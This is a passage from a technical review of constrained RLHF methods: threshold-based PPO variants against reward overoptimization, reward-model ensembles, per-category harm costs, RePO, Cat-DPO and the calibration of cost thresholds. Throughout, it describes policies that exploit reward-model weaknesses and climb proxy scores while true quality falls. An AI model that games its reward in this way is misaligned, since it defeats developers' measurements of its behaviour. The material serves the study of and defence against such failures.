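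In all three constrained methods, noisy estimates can make the multipliers unstable, so the team bounded them. A sigmoid keeps the multipliers for floors and ceilings between 0 and 1, and a hyperbolic tangent keeps those for targets between −1 and 1. With two components and bounded multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$, the policy of μ-PPO or ξ-PPO trains on

$$A = (2 - m_1 - m_2)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}} + m_1 A_1 + m_2 A_2,$$

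where each advantage $A_i$ measures how much better a token did than expected on that signal. If METEOR is below its floor and has a multiplier of 0.9, while intent is above its floor and has one of 0.2, the weights on closeness, METEOR and intent are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If both scores stay far below their floors, both multipliers approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero.

When only one floor is hard to reach, the bound on the multipliers may leave the policy short of it. Once the other multiplier has fallen to zero, the violated component can never have more weight than closeness. An ordinary multiplier would keep growing until the policy met the floor.

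Two further changes helped in practice. The team kept the momentum of the multiplier updates low, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy met a constraint. They also measured violations using the rewards of the sampled replies rather than the network's own predictions, which are inaccurate early in training.

### Results on GPT-2

Each method trained for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the ordinary PPO baseline fairly, choosing its weights from ten preliminary runs, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. The baseline also had something like a constraint on distance, an adaptive KL coefficient that rises when the divergence exceeds a set level and falls otherwise. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO still reached higher evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The differences look modest, since the scores for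 all the methods fit on a plot that runs from 0.58 to 0.70, but the paper gives no table of final values.

The constraints mostly worked as intended. ξ-PPO came close to both targets, and All-PPO stayed below both ceilings. μ-PPO reached both floors, but its intent reward kept rising past the floor, as in the example above. The team suspects that this explains μ-PPO's slightly lower final score.

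All-PPO did worse than the other two, which the team attributes to instability. An appendix illustrates the problem with a single run in which the multipliers and rewards swing widely. Averages over several seeds can hide such swings. The example isn't entirely clear, because the paper attributes it to All-PPO but the plotted multipliers go below zero, which can't happen with the sigmoid listed for that method.

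PPO-SAT is meant to test whether fixed weights would do as well with the same proxy points. It did worse than ξ-PPO and μ-PPO, but it isn't a strong comparison. Its formula penalizes the squared distance between a score and its proxy point. The intent score of a single line is either 0 or 1, so with a proxy point of 0.48, a matching line gets a penalty of 0.27 and a non-matching one gets 0.23. If the code applies the formula to each line as written, PPO-SAT has almost no incentive to reach the intent target, and the penalty slightly favors lines that don't match.

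ξ-PPO was sensitive to the choice of thresholds. With thresholds 10% lower, it improved faster at first, because it met the targets sooner and could start moving back toward the reference model, but it leveled off at a lower evaluation score. With thresholds 10% higher, it ignored the KL term and pushed both rewards past the useful range, which is the overoptimization the thresholds were meant to prevent. The higher thresholds, 0.253 and 0.528, are just beyond the range over which the paper plots its fitted surface, so they may have been unattainable. In that case, the bounded multipliers would rise toward 1 and the weight on the KL term would fall toward 0, which fits the reported behavior.

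Thresholds taken from the joint surface also did better than those from the single-reward runs. This is the paper's best evidence that interactions between components matter in practice, whatever their cause. ξ-PPO was the constrained method that held up better than PPO in the longer runs described earlier.

Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that the gains come from learning the policy and the weights together. They point out that fixing the multipliers at their optimal values from the start is not guaranteed to lead to a solution. This is less of a concern with a KL term, given the strong-duality result in the previous section. A network trained for a limited number of steps may still benefit from weights that change as it learns, but the experiments don't separate this from the benefit of better weights at the end.

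### Searching for thresholds during training

Ten preliminary runs take 1.28 million training steps before the final run starts. To reduce this number, Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the thresholds within a single run with the Nelder-Mead method, a search procedure that uses measured values rather than gradients.

For two components, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form the corners of a triangle. ξ-PPO trains toward each pair, and the team measures the evaluation score when the policy reaches it. The search then replaces the worst corner with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the new corner is very good, the search tries a step further in the same direction. If it is poor, the search tries a point closer in, and if that fails, it shrinks the triangle toward the best corner.

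The search avoided wasting computation in three ways. Its first corners were threshold pairs made by slightly and randomly changing the untrained model's scores, because arbitrary pairs, such as a very high METEOR threshold with a very low intent threshold, were often impossible to reach. No pair could take up more than an eighth of the run. If the search proposed a pair within 5% of one it had already reached, it reused the old evaluation score.

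The run took 256,000 steps, or about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 8 to 10 hours for each ordinary run. It reached a strong final score with a fraction of the total compute. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, and others stopped at a lower local peak. The team adds that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a decent pair.

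The search quickly gets harder with more components. It needs one more corner than there are components, so ten components require evaluating eleven corners before the first improvement. Each evaluation can take up to an eighth of a run, so this first round might not fit in one run. The surface method scales no better. A polynomial of degree 10, the kind the paper fits, has 66 coefficients for two components, 3,003 for five and 184,756 for ten.

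### Why a threshold on the score may not be enough

Every version of the method needs some access to the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. In a real project, that means collecting human ratings during training, and the team could also use those ratings to decide when to stop. With a single reward, a threshold is hard to distinguish from careful early stopping or a well-chosen KL coefficient. Thresholds are easier to justify with several reward components, because early stopping applies the same stopping time to all of them.

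The ratings also go out of date when a component model is updated, because the new version has a new scale and a new proxy point. If the joint proxy points depend on how the components interact, replacing one component may shift the right thresholds for the rest.

A proxy point may depend on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so in their setting the gold score would peak at a higher proxy score with the penalty than without it. Moskovitz and colleagues found their proxy points without a penalty and then used them in training that minimizes KL divergence, so their thresholds could have been too low. The poor results with thresholds 10% higher suggest that any such error was small.

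The constraint applies only to the average score, so some responses can score extremely high while others score low. Even if every response has the same score, some may be good answers while others exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The preference for staying close to the reference model helps choose between policies that produce these different kinds of responses, but only if training comes near the optimum.

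Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found a similar problem when they used ξ-PPO as a baseline with a learned reward model. They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a gold model of 8 billion. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall, and chose the most conservative value. The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. Training was also unstable, and response length varied unpredictably.

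Their explanation is that reinforcement learning leads the policy to produce kinds of text the reward model never saw in training. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that was very improbable given the reward model's training data. In comparisons of the policy's responses with the initial model's, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs for supported responses, but on only 58% to 62% for unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Their method gives unsupported tokens a very low value, so the policy learns to avoid them. This method reached the highest gold scores of those they compared.

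This is a fair test of whether a developer can use a score to decide where to stop, but a weak test of the original method. It used only one reward model, so it didn't test the method's ability to balance several components. The team also replaced the hyperbolic tangent with clipping because, with so few update steps, the smooth bound kept multipliers high for too long. And authors usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a baseline. Li and colleagues have since proposed an "optimistic" version of primal-dual training with a convergence guarantee for the final policy, which may reduce the instability but doesn't address unsupported text.

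No one seems to have repeated the original experiment with several learned reward models on a current language model. Dai, Chen and colleagues list extending their own method to several rewards as future work. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies thresholds and multipliers to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The paper uses them to enforce specified behaviors rather than to hold learned rewards at their proxy points.

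Other work on multiple rewards confirms the problem with fixed weights but treats it differently. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tended to optimize rewards that varied a lot and ignore those that varied little. For example, when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on machine translation, GRPO made its translations more readable but less faithful to the source. MO-GRPO corrects this by balancing the influence of the rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that changing fixed weights affected when an auxiliary reward took over training, but not where it ended up. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the variance of the signals to adjust the weight of each preference dimension and the KL coefficient during training. None of these adjustments requires a measured proxy point, so they take less work to use, but they also don't tell the developer at what level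 a reward should stop rising.

### Reward-model ensembles as an alternative

Another remedy is to train several reward models for the same thing and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores for each response. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus a multiple of the variance:

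$$r_{\mathrm{UWO}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \kappa\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(r_j(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

If four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, the plain average is 2, twice the score that four of the five models gave. The worst-case score is 1. The variance is 4, so with $\kappa = 0.5$, the value that worked best in the best-of-$n$ tests, the uncertainty-weighted score is $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. Unlike a threshold on an average, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules act on individual responses, and neither requires locating a proxy point.

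With best-of-$n$ sampling, both rules eliminated overoptimization in tests with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With PPO, they reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. These results come from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a synthetic gold model. The team used the gold score to choose the KL penalty for each method, so the ensembles also relied partly on the true objective.

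Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds are more robust than those whose members differ only in fine-tuning, but even their members share some failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four models from different families. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging is less cautious than worst-case scoring, so this result is weaker evidence about worst-case scoring.

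Dai, Chen and colleagues tested both cautious rules with four reward models in synthetic experiments and found that both can still overoptimize. They also ran a more realistic comparison, without ξ-PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary PPO won 51% of comparisons with the initial model halfway through training and 47% at the end, after 158 steps. The worst-case ensemble declined less, from 53% to 52%, but improved little on the initial model. Dai, Chen and colleagues' own method rose from 58% to 62%.

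The other drawback of ensembles is the compute they need, since each member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less, including ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single model, fine-tuned to lower the scores of the responses that best-of-$n$ sampling would pick while still predicting the human comparisons. On a summarization task, this raised the share of sampled summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%.

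*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, covers another option that comes closer to a ceiling. This method reshapes each reward so that the policy gains less and less from raising a score that is already high. It has no multiplier that could oscillate, but the developer still has to decide where the reward curve should flatten, and the right place depends on where the score stops tracking quality.

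## Separate cost signals for separate kinds of harm

Developers can split harm into components, as they do with quality, and the labels for this already exist. For Safe RLHF, annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm, but Dai and colleagues merged these checks into a single safe/unsafe label for their one cost model. They left further preference categories to future work.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same university, has finer labels. Its 265,000 question-answer pairs are labeled with 19 harm categories, including violence, privacy violation, copyright and animal abuse, and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief and people recover from it without help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international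 resources to repair. But when the team trained language models on this data, it again used one cost model and a single safe/unsafe label, so an insult and human trafficking get the same label. The cost model can learn that one is worse only from the comparisons, in which annotators picked the more harmful of two responses.

With a single cost that averages different kinds of harm, a developer can't be stricter about one kind than another or tell which kind is causing a problem.

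### Compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for what happens when very safe responses offset unsafe ones in an average. In the paper's example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a threshold of 0, although the second response is unsafe.

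The same thing can happen between categories. Suppose 90% of prompts invite a common kind of harm and 10% a rare kind. A harmful reply has a cost of 1 and a harmless one a cost of 0, so the average cost is simply the rate of harm. The reference model gives a harmful reply half the time, and $\beta = 1$. A harmful reply earns one extra point of reward in the common category and four in the rare one. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

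| Limit | Penalty per harmful reply (common, rare) | Harm rate, common | Harm rate, rare | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% overall | 3.89, 3.89 | 5% | 53% | −0.18 |
| 1.5% overall | 6.20, 6.20 | 0.6% | 10% | −0.58 |
| 10% in each category | 3.20, 6.20 | 10% | 10% | −0.24 |

With a single 10% limit on harmful replies overall, the policy satisfies the constraint exactly even though more than half of its replies in the rare category are harmful. A single multiplier applies the same penalty to harm in every category, so the policy reduces harm where that sacrifices little reward and keeps it where it raises reward most. The rare category is also so small that even if every reply in it were harmful, those replies alone would only just reach the limit.

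A developer can protect the rare category with a single cost by lowering the overall limit to 1.5%. But this forces the common category down to 0.6%, far below what the developer asked for, and greatly reduces the objective. In a real model, some of that reduction would probably show up as over-refusal. Separate limits bring both categories to 10% with a much smaller reduction in the objective.

Using separate cost models doesn't by itself stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, because the result also depends on which prompts go into each average. If a privacy cost model gives −3 to the 90% of responses that have nothing to do with privacy and 8 to the rest, its average is −1.9, well below zero. Each average has to cover only the prompts where that kind of harm can arise.

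### Rectified policy optimization

Peng and colleagues deal with compensation by going back to what Safe RLHF originally aimed for, a cost of at most zero for every response. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(0, c)$, so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5. The average is now 2.5, and the violation is visible. The policy maximizes

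$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, c)], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,c)],\; \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

The algorithm divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the policy on helpfulness alone for safe responses, and on the same combination of reward and cost as Safe RLHF for unsafe ones.

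The penalty $\lambda$ can only grow, and Peng and colleagues stress that it isn't a Lagrange multiplier. No policy can push the average of a non-negative quantity below zero, so the Slater condition fails, and so does the usual duality argument. The cap $\lambda_{\max}$ keeps the penalty manageable, but if a run is long enough to reach the cap, the method ends up with a fixed weight that the developer chose in advance.

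One experiment isolates compensation fairly well. It started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made the model no safer, while training with the rectified penalty steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The main experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in successive DPO stages.

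| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
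| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The first row is an example of compensation, because the average cost is far below zero but more than 9% of responses are still unsafe. It is less clear how much of RePO's advantage comes from rectification. RePO also has the lowest average cost, so its training may simply have put more weight on safety. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but the Alpaca baselines appear to be models that other groups had already released, presumably trained with different settings. The cost model that judged the responses also supplied the training signal. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses unsafe.

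RePO also has only one cost, so it can't set different limits for different harms. In the two-category example, every cost is 0 or 1, so rectification has no effect. The penalty would keep growing and drive harm toward zero in both categories, much faster in the common one. That suits a developer who wants no harm of any kind, but not one who would accept some minor harm to avoid over-refusal.

Still, a general method may help every category. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to do better in their worst cases, without a separate signal for each harm. On severe prompts from 17 categories, the average over the worst quarter of cases was at least 64% of the overall average in most categories, compared with 10% to 32% for supervised fine-tuning. The gains were similar across kinds of harm, although some categories had few prompts.

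### Cat-DPO and adaptive margins

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own signal. They argue that applying a single safety score equally to every preference pair produces a model that looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. They therefore treat alignment as a constrained problem with a separate safety requirement for each category, and derive from it a version of DPO with an adaptive safety margin per category.

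A margin usually enters the DPO loss as follows. For a pair with a safe response $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$, let

$$u = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u|x)}$$

measure how far training has moved the model toward the safe response. With a margin $m$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u - m)$, and the force of each update is proportional to $\sigma(m - u)$. At $u = 2$ and without a margin, that force is 0.12, so the pair has little influence left. A margin of 2 raises it to 0.5, as if the model had learned nothing yet from the pair.

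An earlier method, SafeDPO, uses one fixed margin. According to *BSO* (2026), it swaps the two responses wherever annotators preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and applies the margin only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In Cat-DPO, each category has its own margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes as its responses become safer. Hard categories therefore keep a strong training signal after the model has learned the easy ones.

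This looks a lot like a multiplier, which also rises during a violation and falls when there is slack. The difference lies in what each number does to the policy. From the formula for the best policy,

$$u = r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_u) + \lambda\,\big(c(x,y_u) - c(x,y_s)\big),$$

so a multiplier moves the model further when the gap in cost is larger. A margin for a whole category adds the same amount to every pair in it, whether the unsafe response is slightly or extremely harmful.

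If every cost is 0 or 1 and the labels record which response people found more helpful, minimizing the loss gives $u = r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_u) + m$, so a margin of $m$ has the same effect as a multiplier of $m$. But if the labels always favor the safe response, as they do after SafeDPO's swaps, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows and has no finite minimum. The margin then controls how hard training pushes $u$ up and no longer acts as a constraint multiplier. *BSO* makes the related criticism that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the constrained objective.

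Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference-learning methods. Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness, and it reduced both the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst category. The benchmark site WizWand lists PKU-SafeRLHF and XSTest among the method's test sets. It lists a compliance score of 77.5 on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal using harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

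The smaller gap is encouraging, but a gap can also shrink because the best category gets worse. In the two-category example, separate limits lowered the rate in the rare category from 53% to 10% but let the rate in the common one rise from 5% to 10%. Cat-DPO's average improved, which suggests that its gap didn't shrink mainly for this reason. A developer with a limit for each category would still want to know the harm rate in the worst one.

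Two other methods use categories in different ways. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers the model during generation without changing its weights. For each harm category, it averages the model's internal states on safe and on unsafe examples, then checks which average the current state is closer to. It uses held-out examples from each category to set where that category's risk score starts to rise, so each category has its own threshold but no multiplier. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls its rewards "category-aware", but its two categories are harmful and benign prompts. The reward prioritizes safety on harmful prompts and uses the minimum operator on benign ones, so that a safe but useless answer can't score well.

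### Protecting a second population

People can also disagree about what counts as harm or good service, and a single model trained on everyone's preferences then tends to favor the majority. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if every user penalizes unsafe behavior strongly enough, a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons still ranks safe behavior above unsafe behavior, but it gives too much reward to whatever the majority likes. Pooling therefore does more damage where groups disagree about safety than where they agree.

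In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) fit separate reward models to the preferences of a target population and a protected group, who judge the same pairs of responses. The policy maximizes the target population's reward, with the usual KL penalty, under the constraint that the protected group's average reward stays at or above a minimum.

Both rewards are estimates, so a policy that meets the limit under the estimated reward may miss it under the true one. Latham and Moharrami bound the error in the protected group's reward by some $\varepsilon$ with high probability. They show that the policy falls short of the required minimum by at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term inversely proportional to the number of optimization steps. A more cautious version adds a buffer of $\varepsilon$ to the required minimum, so the policy meets the true limit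 whenever the error bound holds. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, a group with a quarter of the data needs a buffer about twice as large. Small groups, which are often the ones a developer wants to protect, would therefore need the largest buffers.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and that the algorithm computes averages over prompts and responses exactly. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, so good treatment on some prompts can compensate for bad treatment on others. With several protected groups, the error bounds grow only slightly, but one policy has to satisfy every group's constraint by some margin, and the guarantees on the number of optimization steps no longer apply.

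Without data from two populations, Latham and Moharrami used the PKU-SafeRLHF labels for their main experiment, with safety as the objective and helpfulness standing in for the protected group. The policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt. They set the minimum helpfulness at 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness to the best achievable. The learned policy came within 0.001 of this minimum on the training data and met it on the test data, while the safety score also rose. This shows that the optimization works on two learned scores, but not yet whether a real minority would be better off. Latham and Moharrami point out that such a conclusion would need an identified group and a justified threshold.

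### The case against splitting

More cost models mean less data for each. If all 265,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF were harmful and each fell into exactly one category, the categories would average about 14,000 pairs each. Many have fewer harmful examples than that, and Ji and colleagues plan to collect more for the underrepresented ones.

The comparisons are even harder to divide. Annotators judged which of two responses was more harmful overall, not which was worse for privacy. A privacy cost model would therefore have yes/no labels but few usable comparisons, perhaps only those between two responses that both violate privacy. Dai and colleagues found that comparisons matter, since harmfulness fell much less when they used a safety classifier's output as the cost than when they used the full cost model.

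Categories also overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and insults are clearly linked to discrimination, as are privacy violations to cybercrime. A fraud scheme could then incur two penalties for one harm. Most other pairs had low or negative correlations, so the problem is limited to parts of the list. But Ji and colleagues found that finer categories were harder to keep distinct, and their annotators didn't always agree on them. A classifier trained on the labels got the categories exactly right 71.3% of the time.

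Splitting by severity would need only three costs and would let a developer be strict about severe harm and lenient about minor harm. But severity is hard to classify. The same classifier recognized 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. Unless the cost model did considerably better, a constraint on severe harm would miss many of the most harmful responses.

Smaller categories also make the multipliers noisier. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average over a batch of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.4. If the batch is divided evenly among 19 categories, each average covers only about seven responses and has a standard error of 1.9. A moving average over several batches would reduce the noise, but the multipliers would react more slowly.

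If each of the 19 harm categories has its own constraint, someone has to justify 19 thresholds, or 57 if each severity level gets its own. Some of these constraints may be redundant or conflict. A list of categories can also leave harms out, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. A harm that fits none of the categories would not be constrained, whereas a general cost model might catch it. So it seems more sensible to keep a general cost and add separate ones for a few harms that are rare, serious and easy to recognize than to replace the general cost with 19 others.

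### Agents that use tools

The argument for separate costs is stronger for agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. An agent can leak private data, take an irreversible action such as deleting files, or make too many tool calls, and these harms have no common unit. Suppose a single cost counts 1 for each tool call and 50 for a leak. An agent that saves five calls per task can then leak data in one task out of ten without raising its average cost. Separate limits on tool calls and leaks prevent this trade-off. Some of the objections above are also weaker here, because tool calls can be counted exactly from a log, without annotators or a learned cost model.

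Even so, no published work seems to train a tool-using language agent with separate multipliers for risks like these, although the algorithms would allow it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives each constraint its own multiplier, but two later projects that build on it use a single safety multiplier. One of them, *SafeDojo* (2026), trains models that control robots from images and instructions.

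The other, *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), studies something closer to a tool-using agent. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to act as a general practitioner, and caps the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. The constrained agent did better than one trained with ordinary GRPO on a fixed combination of rewards, and its diagnostic accuracy was 11.8 points higher. But it still missed 82.1% of the referrals that patients needed, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary version. The cap may be part of the reason, because it can stop the multiplier from rising before the agent meets its safety limit. Referring too few patients and referring too many are also opposite mistakes, and with a single multiplier the developer can't tighten the limit on one without changing the pressure on the other.

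## What a threshold on a learned cost measures

Setting a limit of 0 on both a privacy cost and a violence cost does not necessarily make the two limits equally strict, because a Bradley-Terry cost model has no natural zero. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the cost leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The zero can therefore differ between prompts as well.

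Suppose one cost model gives the two responses to prompt A costs of 1 and 3, and the two responses to prompt B costs of −4 and −2. A second cost model agrees on prompt A but gives 1 and 3 on prompt B as well. Both predict every comparison equally well. If each response is equally common, the first model's average cost is −0.5 and the second's is 2, so the same policy meets a threshold of 0 under one and violates it under the other. In general,

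$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y) + f(x)] \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d - \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)].$$

For a given multiplier, the shift doesn't affect the best policy, because it adds the same amount to the cost of every response to a prompt. It only moves the threshold, by an amount that depends on the prompts, so a different mix of prompts changes how strict the limit is.

The unit is less arbitrary, but it depends on how consistently annotators rank the responses, so it still doesn't measure harm. If annotators find privacy violations harder to rank than violent content, the privacy scores will lie closer together, even if the violations are just as serious. Lowering both average scores by one point can therefore reduce harm by quite different amounts in the two categories.

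### A zero on the border of safety

The safe/unsafe labels in Safe RLHF set the zero point of the learned cost separately for each prompt, because they act as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response. This makes a threshold of 0 meaningful, but other thresholds still aren't rates of harm. If the labels alone determined the scores, a response with a cost of −3 would have a 4.7% chance of being labeled unsafe. An average cost of −3 is even less informative, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

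Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can also push the zero out of place. When annotators compare two safe responses, they still have to call one more harmful, and the loss then raises its score. With $K$ responses to a prompt there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels, so the comparisons could overwhelm the labels. In the paper's example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of $C_1 = -0.9$, and a slightly less safe one has cost $C_2$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

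$$\sigma(C_2) = \frac{N}{K}\,\sigma(C_1 - C_2),$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. With five responses, $N/K$ is 2 and $C_2$ comes out at about 0.1, so a response that annotators labeled safe counts as unsafe.

The example doesn't match the loss it is used to criticize. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every pair contributes one comparison and a label term for each of its two responses, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With that count, $N/K$ becomes 1 and $C_2$ is −0.45, on the safe side. Safe responses also stay on the safe side in larger sets. At a cost of zero, each label term lowers a safe response's cost with a gradient of size 1/2, while a comparison with a safer response at cost $C_j < 0$ raises it with a gradient of size $\sigma(C_j)$, which is less than 1/2. The example also depends on holding $C_1$ fixed. If training could lower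 it too, both scores would keep falling, because the ranking and the labels don't conflict.

The paper's measurements are harder to dismiss. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model was highly sensitive to certain words, and it scored one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Since the same kind of cost model classified about 85% or more of responses correctly on Dai and colleagues' own test data, the most likely explanation is that a score of zero doesn't separate safe from unsafe responses as well on other prompts. If so, a threshold of 0 would require much more caution than the developer intended.

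### Margins over the reference model

Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a zero. They require the trained model to improve on the reference model by a margin $b_i$. In terms of costs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_i] \ge b_i.$$

Both averages use the same prompts, so any shift $f(x)$ cancels. For a fixed cost model, this is the usual constraint with $d_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c_i] - b_i$, so the algorithms don't change.

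The cancellation also helps when the cost model is approximate. Huang and colleagues measure its error by how well it reproduces the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt, which a model can learn from comparison data. If that error is small on the reference model's responses, the trained policy falls short of the true margin by an amount of the same order. They predicted the margin under their proxy cost model for eight values of the multiplier, then trained a language model with each value. Six predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured margin, and in the other two the trained model was slightly safer than predicted.

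A margin sets how much a model must improve on its reference, not how safe it must be. If the reference is dangerous, a model may meet a large margin and still be dangerous. The requirement also changes with the reference. In Safe RLHF, each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, so keeping the same margin would require further improvement every round. Units still differ between costs, so a margin of 1 on privacy doesn't equal a margin of 1 on violence.

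### Costs whose average is a rate

The cost can also be binary, with 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Its average is then the fraction of responses that are harmful, so a threshold of 0.05 allows harm in at most 5% of responses. Limits on different harms can be compared as frequencies, but mild and severe cases count the same.

Pandit and colleagues replace the pairwise cost model with a classifier of this kind, trained on 2,500 labeled prompt-response pairs. It classified 786 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, and experts agreed on 714 of those. On XSTest, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.91 on the Safe RLHF responses, versus the old cost model's 0.07. The labels are deliberately strict, so anything that could assist misuse counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

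A classifier outputs a probability of harm rather than a yes or no. The average probability equals the rate of harm only if the classifier's probabilities are correct on average, and people usually choose classifiers for how well they rank responses, which doesn't ensure this. For example, squaring every probability would lower the average without changing the ranking.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what such an error does to a constraint. Let $h$ be the true rate of harm, $\varepsilon$ the threshold (Han calls it a budget), and $b$ the scorer's bias, so the scorer's average is $h + b$. Apart from noise, the multiplier can come to rest in only three ways:

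- Between zero and its cap, where the scorer's average must equal the budget. The true rate is then $h = \varepsilon - b$.
- At zero, where $h \le \varepsilon - b$. If the scorer underestimates harm enough, this is true from the start and the constraint never takes effect.
- At its cap, where $h \ge \varepsilon - b$. If the scorer overestimates harm enough, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the cap determines the result.

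The proof takes one line, because the multiplier moves in proportion to $h + b - \varepsilon$ unless it is at a limit. The bias can change as the policy changes, so correcting it once at the start may not be enough.

### Two budgets on a vision-language model

Han tested this on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The average probability of giving usable help on harmful prompts had to stay at or below 10%, as did the average probability of refusing benign prompts. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model supplied these probabilities by answering yes/no questions about each response, and a separate language model judged the final results.

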